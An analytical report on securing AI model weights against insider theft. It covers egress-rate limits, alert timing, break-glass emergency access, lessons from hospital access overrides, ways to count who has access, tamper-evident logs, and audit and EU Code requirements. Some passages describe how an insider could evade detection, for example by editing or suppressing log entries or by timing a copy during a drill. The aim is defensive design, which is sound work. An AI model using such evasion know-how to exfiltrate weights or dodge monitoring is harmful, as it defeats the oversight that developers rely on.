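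Thiergart and colleagues propose several ways to reduce the data that leaves the protected area. A developer could remove the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combine many results into one, or place systems that need a lot of data inside the area. They want hardware to cap the outgoing data so that the weights can't leave within a useful time even if nobody detects the attempt. The cap could make it much harder for a company to train one model across several sites, because any transfer above it would have to travel on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that such training may be infeasible.

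The approach also assumes that the weights are much larger than the output the company legitimately needs. Thiergart and colleagues say other controls would be needed if this stopped being true, and RAND makes a similar point about small models with dangerous capabilities. Someone could copy out a 10 GB model through a channel that would take years to transmit a 1 TB model.

Short grants help most against someone who has an account but no grant, especially if an approver is likely to refuse a false request. If someone already has a grant and can run any code, only an output limit slows the copying enough for the company to intervene. Most companies need both, because an output limit doesn't stop an unauthorized person from using the weights inside the protected machine.

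### Whether an alert comes in time

An alert lowers the risk of theft only if a person or an automatic system can act on it before the copy is complete. A security team that takes five minutes to notice a suspicious transfer and another 20 to stop it will be too late if the file takes 13 minutes to copy. The alert may still help the company learn that its model has been stolen and identify the thief.

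When Anthropic learned in April 2026 that contractors had reached models outside their assigned work, it contained the problem within 90 minutes, according to The Next Web. The route had been open for weeks by then. An attempt to copy weights might have triggered an alarm much sooner, but 90 minutes is still enough to copy a 1 TB file six times at 10 gigabits a second.

A physical alarm can stop a copy only if guards arrive before it finishes. Thiergart and colleagues adopt US government standards for secure rooms, which require guards to respond within 5 minutes if sensitive material is stored in the open and within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Guards arriving at the 5-minute limit could interrupt a 13-minute copy, but those arriving at the 15-minute limit would be too late. If the thief needed only 100 GB, the copy would take 80 seconds and finish well before either limit.

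A company can find a safe limit on output rate by dividing the effective size of the weights by the total time it needs to notice and stop a theft, and should keep output below that limit. For an effective size of 100 GB and a total of 90 minutes, the limit is about 150 megabits a second. If the company might need two weeks to notice, the limit falls to about 660 kilobits a second. A company that detects theft faster can therefore allow its researchers more output without accepting more risk.

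Automatic blocking can be much faster than a human response. If software stopped a 10-gigabit-per-second transfer after ten seconds, 12.5 GB would have left, or a little over 1 percent of a 1 TB file. RAND isn't sure whether so small a share of the weights would be useful to a thief. Automatic blocking is difficult because a legitimate copy to a new data center looks much like a theft. Advance approval helps because the software can allow approved transfers and block the rest.

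If a company issues dozens of grants a day and each one triggers an alert, staff will soon start ignoring the alerts. An unusual event during a grant, such as a sudden increase in outgoing data, deserves more attention. At SL4, RAND wants an alert for any communication that doesn't match a small set of well-understood uses. This should catch more attacks, but staff will have to investigate every new kind of legitimate work.

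Some alerts could come before a thief finds the real weights. RAND suggests leaving a false copy on a poorly protected server that no employee has permission to use. Opening the copy would trigger an alarm and give the security team time to respond. Many experts doubt that these traps work, and an authorized employee like Ruth would have no reason to open the false copy. Anthropic included such traps among its security measures in 2025.

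In May 2025, Anthropic was also introducing egress bandwidth controls, which limit how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its weights. It described them as preliminary and more experimental than its other security measures. It expected the limits would eventually be so low that even an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to steal a model before being detected. When the controls detected unusual traffic, security systems could block it.

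The controls had already been useful in another way, because Anthropic had to find out how data was leaving its systems before it could limit the flow. The company thought it might eventually have to move its weights to networks with no outside connection, and saw the limits as preparation for that. Its later promise to maintain or improve its 2025 protections doesn't show whether the limits have become low enough to stop a theft in progress. Until they have, an employee with a valid eight-hour grant may be able to finish copying before anyone responds to an alert.

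## Break-glass access

Unlike Ruth and Helen, Yusuf, who is on call for outages, can open the weight file without asking first. His break-glass access is an emergency route that skips the normal approval, sets off an alert and leads to a review afterwards. An approver who distrusts a just-in-time request can refuse it before the file is opened, but Yusuf's reviewers can only judge what he has already done.

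Just-in-time access without a human approver can look much like break-glass access, since the file opens as soon as someone asks, but software still checks the request against the company's rules. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in Google's book *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, describes a break-glass mechanism as one that bypasses the authorization system completely. Break-glass access can therefore remove both the approver and the usual limits on which files Yusuf may open and for how long. A cap on outgoing data would still apply if the company had built it into its network hardware.

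Barrett and colleagues also use "break-glass" more loosely, for very broad access that an engineer gets for an unusual task with a colleague's approval. An engineer who needs that approval is in Helen's position, not Yusuf's.

### When nobody can approve a request

If a faulty update makes the access system refuse everyone, including the engineers who could repair it, somebody has to bypass the system to fix it. Microsoft lists other ways for administrators to lose access, such as a phone network failure that stops them from completing the sign-in check, or the departure of the person who last held the most powerful role. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Enterprise users* adds the case in which an attacker has compromised every administrator's account.

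Removing all standing privileges creates another way to get locked out, so it requires an emergency route. In Microsoft's example, every top administrator is only eligible for the role, activating it requires approval, and the customer has not chosen any approvers. By default, the approvers are the administrators whose role is active. Since none is active, nobody can approve anyone, and the customer can no longer administer its own system.

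An emergency route doesn't have to reach the weights. Yusuf can restart a server, redirect users to another data center or repair the access rules without reading a weight file. Even if the copy on one server is corrupt, a tool could replace it from a protected store without showing him the contents. But if his emergency role gives him an administrator's command line on a machine that holds the weights, he can reach them even if nobody intended it. A company therefore has to count people by what the emergency role lets them reach, which may be much more than its purpose requires.

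### Who can break the glass

In one design, the company seals a credential away and appoints custodians. Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts that belong to no individual, with their security keys or smartcards in fireproof safes at separate locations. It tells customers to keep these accounts permanently active, because activation might fail in an emergency, and to exempt them from sign-in policies that could block them.

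A company that follows Microsoft's guidance has standing privilege, even if no employee's own account does. The emergency accounts administer an identity system and don't open a weight store directly, but whoever controls the identity system may be able to grant themselves access to the weights. The entitlement record would list two accounts and no names. If six custodians can each open the safe that holds the credentials, six people can use those accounts, and a count of named individuals would miss all of them.

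A shared credential also makes it harder to tell who used it, since the access log records only the account. The company would need a camera or a sign-out sheet at the safe to identify the custodian. Microsoft offers individual emergency accounts as an alternative, which improves accountability and lets administrators work from elsewhere. A company could instead require two custodians to open the safe together. This would restore a form of advance approval, but one of them might be unreachable.

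Yusuf's company uses a second design, an emergency role for the on-call rota. Barrett and colleagues say that in general only the team responsible for keeping a service running should be able to break the glass. If the mechanism bypasses the network's own checks, they would make it work only from "panic rooms", places with extra physical security. An attacker in another country who had taken over Yusuf's laptop could not use the mechanism. The restriction protects mainly against impostors, because Yusuf himself could still walk into the room.

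The third design lets any member of staff override a refusal by stating a reason. *Fact sheet 14 Access control*, guidance for Norwegian health care, allows an organization to let authorized users grant themselves access to patient records. The user must document the reason, and the organization must follow up each use as a departure from normal procedure. If a developer with 300 engineers adopted this design for its weights, all 300 would count as having access.

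Public statements about approval don't show which break-glass design, if any, a company uses. In 2025, for example, Anthropic mentioned exceptions to its controls without saying whether any of them was an emergency route to weights. A developer could truthfully say that every ordinary request needs a second person's approval and still keep a key in a safe for emergencies.

### Review after the event

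After someone uses an emergency account, Microsoft wants a review team to preserve the logs and decide whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. The team then compares what the person did with what the emergency required.

At Google, teammates do most of the reviewing of each other's break-glass access. According to Barrett and colleagues, a team might go through the events from the last on-call shift at its weekly meeting. Teammates know the work well enough to notice when someone keeps using the emergency route to reach a resource they probably don't need, and they put some social pressure on each other to use safer tools. A central team looks for outside attackers, who may do one or two odd things in each of several teams without any single team noticing.

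Google also asks employees for a reason that software can check, such as a bug report or customer case number. If an employee opens a customer's payment details, the software can confirm that the case belongs to that customer.

Reviewers can judge only what the logs recorded, and an emergency session often leaves a poor record. The log may show that Yusuf opened a command line at 3:10 but not what he typed. Tools that record commands are of limited help, because a knowledgeable insider can "trivially bypass" many of them, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, and Yusuf would have a reason to do so if he were dishonest. Network equipment that he can't control would give reviewers better evidence, since it could at least show how much data left the machine.

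The weekly meeting also comes too late to stop someone from copying the weights. A copy can take minutes, and if Yusuf made one an hour after a meeting, his colleagues wouldn't discuss it for almost seven days.

### What happened in hospitals

Hospitals have more experience with access overrides than almost any other organization, because clinicians can't always predict whose records they will need. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis, argues that availability of information takes precedence over privacy in a crisis.

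Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analyzed the access logs of a hospital's electronic patient records. Staff used exceptions to bypass their normal permissions so often, and in so many parts of their work, that the word "exception" did not fit. Rostad and Edsberg concluded that auditing the log for misuse was infeasible because the log was huge and staff had chosen ready-made reasons or written uninformative ones. The informative reasons showed which needs the ordinary permissions had failed to cover.

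*Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, a later review, gives figures that probably come from the same study. Staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorizing themselves, and about 45 percent of users had done this. The review also mentions 12,298 members of staff, but it is unclear whether these were only the staff who used overrides or all users. If they were all users, about 5,500 people used overrides, and either number is far too large for an emergency procedure.

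The problem persisted elsewhere in Norway. *Styring og kontroll av tilgang til helseopplysninger i elektroniske pasientjournaler*, by Riksrevisjonen, the Office of the Auditor General, sets out findings from 2014 on four hospital trusts. Staff had to justify their access in a box that accepted any word or character. All four trusts had procedures requiring routine log checks, but none did them systematically on their own initiative. They made few checks, mostly when patients asked. The Auditor General thought that whether a trust discovered staff snooping in records would be largely down to chance.

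Two of the findings affect how to count people with access. At two trusts, employees had borrowed each other's usernames and passwords, so the log could show the wrong person. At the University Hospital of North Norway, when one employee used a form of self-granted access, the record also became available to other staff for 24 hours. An emergency route to weights could have the same effect if it switched off the access checks for everyone while Yusuf made his repair. The company would then have to count everyone those checks normally kept out.

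Australia's national health record system, My Health Record, shows that overrides can go wrong even when they are rare. Patients can restrict access to their records, and health workers can override the restriction in an emergency. Government News reports that a 2019 audit found 205 overrides in March of that year, up from 80 the previous July. These were about 0.1 percent of all record accesses, according to *Third party minimum cyber compliance for My Health Record skipped* (2019).

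The audit found that staff had used the override as intended in only 8.2 percent of cases, according to PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk*. *Third party minimum cyber compliance for My Health Record skipped* describes the figure as the share of overrides on records that had a restriction. The other records apparently had nothing to override, so many of the users may have pressed the wrong button rather than deliberately misused the override. Some cases suggested a possible breach of the rules, and Government News says that neither the responsible agency nor the health providers had reported any of these to the privacy regulator.

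*Handling of personal information* (2024), by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies that had used the emergency access function in 2022, according to the central log. Of the 222 that answered a question about how often they had used it, 145 (65 percent) said they had not used it at all, and only 37 gave the right number. Among all respondents, 28 percent said they recorded each use, and fewer than 13 percent reviewed the access logs. Almost half of the 89 with a record-keeping policy said they kept no records.

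Some providers also misunderstood the function's purpose. It is mainly for cases where getting the patient's consent is impracticable, yet 65 respondents gave the patient's consent as a reason for using it.

Overrides on hospital medicine cabinets, which let a nurse take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order, suggest one reason why people use emergency access. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, describes frequent overrides in situations that weren't urgent. Confusion about the rules contributed, and queues at the cabinets could encourage nurses to work around the normal procedure. The review also mentions timely prescribing by doctors as a remedy for habitual overriding.

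### What carries over to engineers

The Norwegian problem would be much smaller here. Yusuf's rota might have a dozen or so members, and even if they used break-glass access once a week between them, there would be only 52 events a year. Reviewing each one for half an hour would take 26 hours a year, so the size of the log would be a poor reason for a company not to review it.

Hospitals have a reason to let many people override access controls, and AI developers mostly lack it. A patient may die if a clinician can't open a record, whereas an engineer who can't open a weight file usually prolongs an outage. The developer can recover from an outage but can't recall a stolen copy of the weights. One misused override could also expose the whole model, while in a hospital it exposes a patient's record.

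The habits probably carry over. Engineers can type a single letter into a box just as nurses can, and if an approval takes three days, they will be tempted to use the emergency button. The Australian survey is the most worrying evidence because medical practices and pharmacies did not notice their own overrides, even though they are usually small workplaces and a central log recorded every override. Yusuf's colleagues could likewise miss an alert sent to a distant security team.

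There is less evidence from ordinary companies. *Policy override in practice* (Bartsch, 2014) covers a year in which employees at a medium-sized company could override the permissions in a business application. One important difficulty was deciding how much an override should allow. Yusuf's role raises the same difficulty, since Yusuf's company could limit it to restarting servers or extend it to everything on them.

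These studies mostly recorded honest staff taking shortcuts, and none measured theft. They are good evidence of how organizations treat overrides but offer little evidence of how often an insider would use one to steal.

### A route used twice a year and one used weekly

Yusuf's company might want to leave the people on the rota out of its count of who has access, on the grounds that emergencies are rare, every use of break-glass access sets off an alarm, and colleagues review each use afterwards. The strength of this argument depends partly on how often people use that access.

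If honest engineers use break-glass access twice a year, a malicious use would be one of three that year. Senior people would probably ask about it the same morning, and Yusuf would know this in advance. If honest engineers use it every week, a malicious use would be one of 53. *Google系统架构解密* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2021), the Chinese edition of Google's book, makes this point about emergency changes to software: every such change should raise an alert and be audited promptly, but if there are too many, reviewers may not be able to tell an attack from legitimate work.

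Weekly use also suggests that break-glass access is no longer an emergency procedure. Barrett and colleagues treat repeated use for the same task as a sign that engineers need a safer tool for it, and warn that audits can turn into "rubber stamps". If break-glass access has become routine, the rota's members are hardly different from Tomas, who has a permanent grant, and the company has no good reason to leave them out when it counts who has access.

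Drills add four or five alerts a year to the two from real use if the company follows Microsoft's recommendation to hold one at least every 90 days. Microsoft also advises telling the security staff beforehand, so that they don't treat the drill as an attack. An insider who knew the date could use the route that day and hope that the alert would pass as part of the test. The security team can guard against this by checking the number and times of the sign-ins against the plan. Skipping the drills would be worse, because, as Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* warns, a company might then discover in a crisis that the credentials had expired or that the alerts didn't work.

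A more basic weakness of the argument that break-glass access is rarely used is that it describes how honest people behave, and a thief needs to use the access only once. Nobody can refuse that use, and the review begins when the weights may already have been stolen. The alarm might deter Yusuf from misusing his access, but it won't deter someone else using his account.

It would also be odd for the company to count Helen but not Yusuf, since she needs an approver's consent and he doesn't. The exception would be if a hardware limit slowed the data so much that the security team, once alerted by the alarm, could always stop a copy before it finished. Yusuf could then work on the machine without being able to steal the model. A company that wants to exclude its on-call engineers should have to show that its security team can always stop a copy in time, and a low number of past emergencies doesn't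 show that.

### A rota that changes every month

Suppose the rota has 14 members, and one person is on duty each week. At the end of every month, two members leave and two other engineers replace them.

All 14 people on the rota belong in the count, even if the emergency role works only during a person's shift and just one of them can use it today. The company has already decided that all of them may have the role, and an intruder who controlled one member's account would wait at most 13 weeks for that person's turn, or less if members can swap shifts among themselves. An engineer who might join next month does not belong in the count, because somebody still has to put her on the rota.

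Whether former members of the rota count as having access depends on how the company removes them. If software ties the role to the rota, they can lose it at once. If the credential is sealed in a safe, they still know the combination until the company changes it. Microsoft recommends changing credentials every 90 days or immediately after a change of staff. If the company changed the combination only once a quarter, as many as six former members could know it just before the change, so 20 people could open the safe while the rota listed 14.

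If nobody rejoined the rota after leaving, 36 different people would serve on it over a calendar year: the original 14 and two more at each of eleven changes. The company would never have more than 14 current members to report. But if it wanted to vet people before trusting them with the weights, it would have to screen all 36, and an attacker looking for someone to bribe would have 36 candidates over the year.

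## Counting the same staff in different ways

Yusuf's rota had 14 members on any one day and 36 over a year. His company could get the 14 from its entitlement record, which lists who may get access. To get the 36, it would need old versions of that list. To find out how many of those people ever opened the weights, it would need its access log, which records what people did.

### Who could get in and who did

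RAND asks for both kinds of record at its lower security levels. At SL1, the company logs which account accessed the weights and when. At SL2, the security team also tracks which people, devices, services, roles and processes have access to which resources, and frequently removes unneeded permissions. That list covers much more than staff, so a company has to separate the people from the other entries before it can report a headcount.

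An entitlement record better shows who could get in. Helen appears in it even if she has never made a request. But it covers only its own system. If the company encrypts the weights, the people who hold the keys matter as much as those who may open the file, and the keys may be in another system with its own list. Experts told RAND that a few people, for example in a legal department, may have break-glass access to all the relevant encryption keys for administrative or compliance reasons. This access particularly concerns RAND because it bypasses many defenses and some of these departments are less technically skilled and easier to attack. A headcount based on the engineering groups would miss these people.

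Untracked copies cause a similar problem. At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may copy the weights to a separate server to work with them, as long as the company protects every copy to the same standard. The entitlement record for the official store doesn't list who can open a copy on a research team's server.

The access log has different gaps. It won't include Helen in a quarter when she asks for nothing. It records accounts, so an intruder who has taken over Ruth's account appears as Ruth. It covers only the routes the company thought to log, which may not include a technician removing a disk. And if the company logs only successful access, it loses the refused requests, which are some of the best evidence of what the approvers do.

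Comparing the two records is more useful than reading either alone. If the log shows a session by someone who wasn't in the entitlement record that day, either the record is wrong or the person bypassed the access controls. If the entitlement record lists someone who hasn't opened the file in a year, the company can probably remove that person's access. Segment made this comparison and found that 60 percent of its privileged access was unused.

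### Logs that an administrator can edit

Suppose Oskar, who can change the access rules alone, wants to copy the weights without anyone knowing. He makes himself eligible, approves his own request from a second account, copies the file and removes himself from the list of eligible staff. The entitlement record now looks the same as it did before. The access log still contains entries that would expose him, but if he can edit the log, he can delete them.

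An auditor who later compared the two records would find that they agreed, but this would prove very little, since Oskar could have made them match himself. A log that administrators can edit is useful for catching honest mistakes and intruders with ordinary accounts, but it is poor evidence about the administrators or any intruder who has taken over one of their accounts.

From SL2 onward, RAND wants companies to record all sensitive interactions in a "write-but-no-edit" system, where people and programs can add entries but not change them. Oskar's change to the eligible list and his copying of the file both count as sensitive, so each should leave an entry he can't erase.

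Oskar may still be able to stop an entry from being written. If he runs the server that sends entries to the log, he can stop it from sending them for ten minutes or make it send false ones. If he also administers the machine that stores the log, he may be able to wipe it. At SL4, RAND therefore wants hardware to protect the monitoring logs, and software to search them for anomalies and raise alerts. One possible design is a one-way cable that carries entries to a separate machine in a room he can't enter. He could still withhold entries, but he couldn't reach the ones already sent.

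A simpler technique reveals tampering but doesn't prevent it. Each log entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from the entry and the fingerprint of the entry before it. Changing an old entry therefore changes every fingerprint that follows. Oskar could recalculate them all, but if an outside auditor receives the latest fingerprint every night, his new fingerprints won't match the auditor's copy. The auditor needs to store only a short string of characters each night, which reveals nothing about the staff. Oskar could still delete an entry from the same afternoon, before the auditor receives a fingerprint that covers it.

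Missing entries are easier to notice when different people run different logs. Oskar might stop the access system from logging what he did, but the storage server may record that someone read the file, and the network equipment may record that a terabyte went out. He would have to control all three systems to hide the theft completely.

### One laboratory, six counts

Even with reliable records, a company has to decide what to count. In an invented example covering a 90-day quarter, or 2,160 hours, eight people at a laboratory hold standing access to the weights. Another 120 are eligible to request temporary access, and 45 of them used a total of 300 eight-hour grants. Twelve people may use break-glass access in an emergency. Three of the twelve are also among the 120, and two of the other nine used break-glass access for four hours each.

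Five policy administrators can change the rules and belong to none of these groups. Another 400 employees could join the eligible group by filling in a form. Nobody joins or leaves any group during the quarter, and no one has two grants at once.

The formulas use one letter for the size of each group: S for standing holders, E for eligible people, B for people with break-glass access, O for those in both E and B, P for policy administrators and F for people who could join by submitting a form. U is the number of eligible people who used a grant, and V is the number of emergency users who weren't eligible. T is the number of hours in the quarter.

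Person-hours of access, H, add up the time for which each person could have opened the file:

H = S × T + (grants × hours per grant) + (emergency sessions × hours per session)

For this laboratory, H = 8 × 2,160 + 300 × 8 + 2 × 4 = 19,688. Dividing by the length of the quarter gives the average number of active holders. The other counts need only addition and subtraction:

| Who counts | Formula | Calculation | Result |
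|---|---|---|---|
| People with standing access | S | 8 | 8 |
| People with active access at an average moment | H ÷ T | 19,688 ÷ 2,160 | About 9 |
| People who had access at some time in the quarter | S + U + V | 8 + 45 + 2 | 55 |
| People who hold access or can get it by request or emergency | S + E + B − O | 8 + 120 + 12 − 3 | 137 |
| The same people and the policy administrators | S + E + B − O + P | 137 + 5 | 142 |
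| The same people and those who could join by form | S + E + B − O + P + F | 142 + 400 | 542 |

The company could truthfully publish any of these counts as the number of people with access to its weights, although the largest is 68 times the smallest. If RAND's limit of 100 people applied, the company would meet it under the first three counts and exceed it under the last three.

The number of active holders rises and falls each day around the average of nine. If all 300 grants fell within the same office hours on the quarter's 64 or so working days, nearly five would be in force at once. The laboratory would then have about 13 active holders at midday on a working day and eight at three in the morning, so a company that wanted a low number could count at night.

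The number of people who had access during a period depends on the length of that period. Over a single day it might be 13. Over a year it could be well above the quarter's 55, because some of the 75 eligible people who did not request access this quarter will need the weights in the next one. Two companies can compare this count only if they use the same period.

The company can take 8, 137 and 142 from its entitlement record if the record covers the emergency route and the rules as well as the weights. It needs the access log to find the 45 and the two, but it couldn't get 55 from the log alone, because a standing holder who never opened the file may not appear there. The 400 appear in neither record, so the company has to find them by comparing the rules for joining the eligible group with its staff list. As with Ingrid, the 400 belong in the total if software accepts every form, but not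 if a manager has to approve each one.

In a real company the groups would overlap in more ways, so merging the lists and removing duplicate names would be safer than subtracting the overlaps from the totals.

### When the standing count falls to zero

Now the laboratory moves its eight standing holders to just-in-time access. It can announce that nobody has standing access to its weights. But the eight have joined the eligible group, which grows from 120 to 128, so the number of people who can get access is still 0 + 128 + 12 − 3 = 137, or 142 with the policy administrators.

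The change still reduces the hours in which a thief could use somebody's grant, by an amount that depends on how often the eight request access. If each takes an eight-hour grant every working day, they hold access for 8 × 64 × 8 = 4,096 person-hours in a quarter instead of 17,280. If they request access only as often as the 45 other users, about 6.7 times each, they hold it for about 427.

| | Before | After, with daily grants | After, with occasional grants |
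|---|---|---|---|
| People with standing access | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Person-hours of access | 19,688 | 6,504 | About 2,835 |
| Average number of active holders | 9.1 | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| People who could get access, with policy administrators | 142 | 142 | 142 |

Person-hours fall by 67 to 86 percent, a considerable improvement that the count of 142 doesn't reflect. A company that reported only a count of zero would imply that it had removed people from the group who could steal the weights, when it had removed nobody. Even that zero is doubtful if the company keeps its emergency accounts permanently active, as Microsoft advises.

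### Weighting people by the chance that controls fail

Neither person-hours nor the 142 accounts for how well the approvers and alerts work. One way to include this is to estimate, for each person, the chance that the controls would fail if that person, or someone using their account, tried to steal the model weights. The sum of these probabilities is an adjusted headcount.

Suppose standing holders and policy administrators each have a weight of 1, meaning that nothing would stop them. Let *w* be the weight of everyone else who can get access by request or emergency. There are 120 + 12 − 3 = 129 of them, so:

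adjusted headcount = (8 + 5) × 1 + 129 × *w*

If *w* is 0.3, the total is 51.7. If *w* is 0.9, it is about 129. Assuming that everyone is equally likely to attempt a theft, the laboratory with strong controls would be about as exposed as one with 52 standing holders and nobody else. With weak controls, it would be about as exposed as if it had given most of its eligible people standing access.

The same sum measures the benefit of just-in-time access. If the eight standing holders become eligible instead, five people have a weight of 1 and 137 have a weight of *w*. The total falls from 52 to 46 if *w* is 0.3, but only from 129 to 128 if *w* is 0.9. Making people request access therefore achieves very little if almost every request succeeds and nobody notices the copying.

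These weights are invented, and some are probably too simple. Nobody can refuse an emergency user, so giving eligible and break-glass people the same weight understates access through the emergency route. If all 12 people with break-glass access had a weight of 1, the total at *w* = 0.3 would rise from 52 to about 60. The 400 people who could join by form could matter even more, because a weight of only 0.1 each would add 40 to the total, slightly more than the 129 people add at 0.3.

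Testing could replace some of the guesses. An eligible person can copy out the weights only if the approver accepts the request and nobody stops the copy in time. If approvers accept half of all false requests and the security team fails to stop 60 percent of the resulting copies, *w* is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Testers could measure how often approvers accept false requests by submitting some. They could measure how often the security team fails to stop a copy by copying out dummy files as large as the weights.

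Even a small test would separate good controls from bad ones, though its estimates would be imprecise. Suppose testers made 20 complete attempts, from a false request to the end of the copy, and six succeeded. The estimate of *w* would be 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.54, and the adjusted headcount would be between about 28 and 83. If 18 succeeded, the headcount would be between about 101 and 140, which doesn't overlap with the first range.

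A company can test the weight of 1 for policy administrators in a similar way, by having a tester make an unauthorized change to the rules and seeing whether a colleague notices and reverses it before anyone can use it. False requests reveal less about dishonest employees than about stolen accounts, so the company might report one total for stolen accounts and a higher one for dishonest staff. It should use these totals only for rough comparisons from one quarter to the next, because people aren't equally likely to attempt a theft and an attacker will look for the weakest account.

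### What a developer could publish and an auditor could check

A developer could publish the size of each group instead of choosing one total. For the invented laboratory, this would take a few lines: 8 standing holders, 120 eligible people, 12 who may break the glass (three of them also eligible), 5 policy administrators and 400 who could join by form. Adding the person-hours would show the benefit of just-in-time access. A few more figures would show whether the controls were doing anything:

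| Subject | What the developer could publish | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Group membership | The size of each group and the overlaps | Membership on dates that the auditor picks |
| Renewals | How many people had a grant on most working days | Each person's grants over the whole quarter |
| Refusals | The number of requests and refusals | Samples of both, and the results of false requests |
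| Approval latency | The median wait and the share approved within seconds | Whether a person or software approved the fastest requests |
| Emergency use | The number of emergencies and drills | The outage, the review and the data that left |

The auditor should choose the dates after the quarter has ended. If a company knows that the auditor will look at the last day of the quarter, it can shrink the eligible group that week and enlarge it afterwards. Random dates can still miss short-lived changes. If a manager added 30 people for nine of the 90 days, one random date would have a 10 percent chance of falling in that period, and the chance that at least one of five dates would do so is about 41 percent.

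A complete history of changes to the group would show the 30 additions, and the auditor could use the random dates to check that the history is accurate. For each date, the auditor would reconstruct the membership from the history and compare it with a copy that the company had saved at the time and couldn't have altered since.

Renewals need checking person by person because some users can have what amounts to standing access even when the average number of grants is low. The laboratory's 45 users took 300 grants over 64 working days, or fewer than seven each. Four of them could have taken a grant every working day, using 256 of the 300, while the other 41 shared the remaining 44. Those four would have had access throughout every working day, although none appeared as a standing holder.

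Latency has the same problem. The median wait could be 25 minutes even if approvers granted a hundred requests within ten seconds each, which is hardly enough time to read the reason. The auditor could ask who approved those requests and whether any of them had ever refused one.

The most useful check may be to start from the storage server's own log. The auditor would sample the occasions when someone read the weight file and look for the permission that allowed each one. In the laboratory, every reading by a person should belong to one of the eight standing holders or fall within one of the 300 grants or two emergency sessions. Any reading that didn't would mean that someone had reached the weights by another route or that the records were incomplete. The auditor could also ask an administrator to try to alter a harmless test entry in the log, since a policy against editing doesn't prove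 that the system prevents it.

These checks would give the auditor a list of people an attacker might want to bribe, and perhaps details of the company's defenses. The company could reduce the danger by replacing names with codes and letting the auditor inspect the records only on the company's premises. The auditor wouldn't need access to the weights. Codes work as well as names for sampling and for counting distinct users, though the auditor would need some real names to confirm that two codes didn't belong to the same person.

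### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with some of these points. The European Commission says its safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act.

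Companies that sign the Code must explicitly authorize only the people and software that need access to unreleased model weights. They must enforce these limits with multifactor authentication and check them at least every six months. The Code doesn't specify whether "authorizing" a person means making them eligible or approving a particular grant, and it doesn't require permissions to expire. Tomas could keep his permanent grant under the Code if someone confirmed twice a year that he still needed it, but RAND's SL3 benchmark rules out persistent access. Someone could also become eligible the day after one check and leave the group the day before the next, so they wouldn't be in the group at either check.

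The Code also requires companies to limit the number of people who have "non-hardened interface-access" to the weights, but doesn't set a maximum. A hardened interface is one that makes the weights difficult to copy out, for example by limiting the output rate. METR (2025), a research organization that evaluates AI models, summarizes the requirement in an example safety framework as limiting "unmonitored internal access", which isn't quite the same. If Ruth used a debugging tool that logged everything but let her copy the whole file, her access would be monitored but not hardened.

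The Code requires background checks for a broader group, namely employees and contractors who "have or might reasonably obtain" read or write access to unreleased weights, or to the systems that manage that access. In the laboratory, this would plainly cover the eight standing holders and very probably everyone who can get access by request or in an emergency. The reference to management systems adds the five policy administrators, for a total of 142. Whether the 400 who could join by form "might reasonably obtain" access is debatable, but would be hard to deny if software accepted every form.

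So the Code limits how many people *have* a risky kind of access and calls for vetting everyone who *might get* access. This fits with counting people like Helen when a company decides whom to screen. It doesn't settle whether they count toward the limit, and a company could read "have" as covering only people whose access is active.

Signatories can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but they have to justify the substitution to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees advanced models. A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download.

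The Code's provisions on auditing are less specific than its provisions on vetting. It calls for regular independent security reviews "as appropriate" where a company's own expertise is inadequate, so a company that considers its expertise adequate may not need one. It also calls for testers to look frequently for gaps in access management, and for "periodic personnel integrity testing" to check the defenses against insiders. The Code doesn't define integrity testing, so false access requests might qualify, but so might a much simpler exercise.

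The company must send the AI Office a report on each model, describing all the security measures and how far they match guidance such as RAND's report on weights. It must include any available reports from external security reviews, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. For its most capable models, it generally has to update the report every six months. The Code doesn't require the report to include the number of people with access, membership lists or logs. If somebody steals the weights, the company normally has five days after becoming aware of the theft to tell the AI Office, but this deadline is of little use if the company's logs are too poor to reveal the theft.

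According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, including the power to request information, were due to begin on August 2, 2026. The Commission could presumably request access records, but that would be part of a regulator's investigation rather than a regular audit.

### Other laws and outside reviewers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer by insiders or outsiders. A company can do this without showing anyone a membership list or an access log. It is less clear whether other state laws or proposals would give an auditor those records.

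Outside evaluators usually test a model's dangerous capabilities rather than check who can reach its weights. Under the Code, independent evaluators receive the access and information they need for these tests, such as past test results and relevant training data, but the information listed doesn't include records of which employees can reach the weights. Evaluators may even add to the number of people with access, because some tests require access to a model's internal workings. The Code tells companies to consider the security risk of such access, and its requirement for background checks still applies.

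Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for outside reviewers who would read its Risk Reports with few or no redactions and publish comments on them. The reviewers would assess whether a report contained enough information to judge the risks. Anthropic expects to spend some time answering their questions, so they could ask how many people may request access to the weights. But they would receive the report, not the underlying records, and would be chosen for their experience in testing AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic must arrange a full review if a report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version omits important information. It must also arrange a review, which may be private, if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one.

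Anthropic commissions another outside review about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review focuses on procedure rather than outcomes, so it could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time without examining any access grants.

General auditing guidance doesn't fill the gap. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* tells auditors to ask whether a company has controls for access to its models. The invented laboratory would pass whether its approvers refused most false requests or approved nearly all of them.

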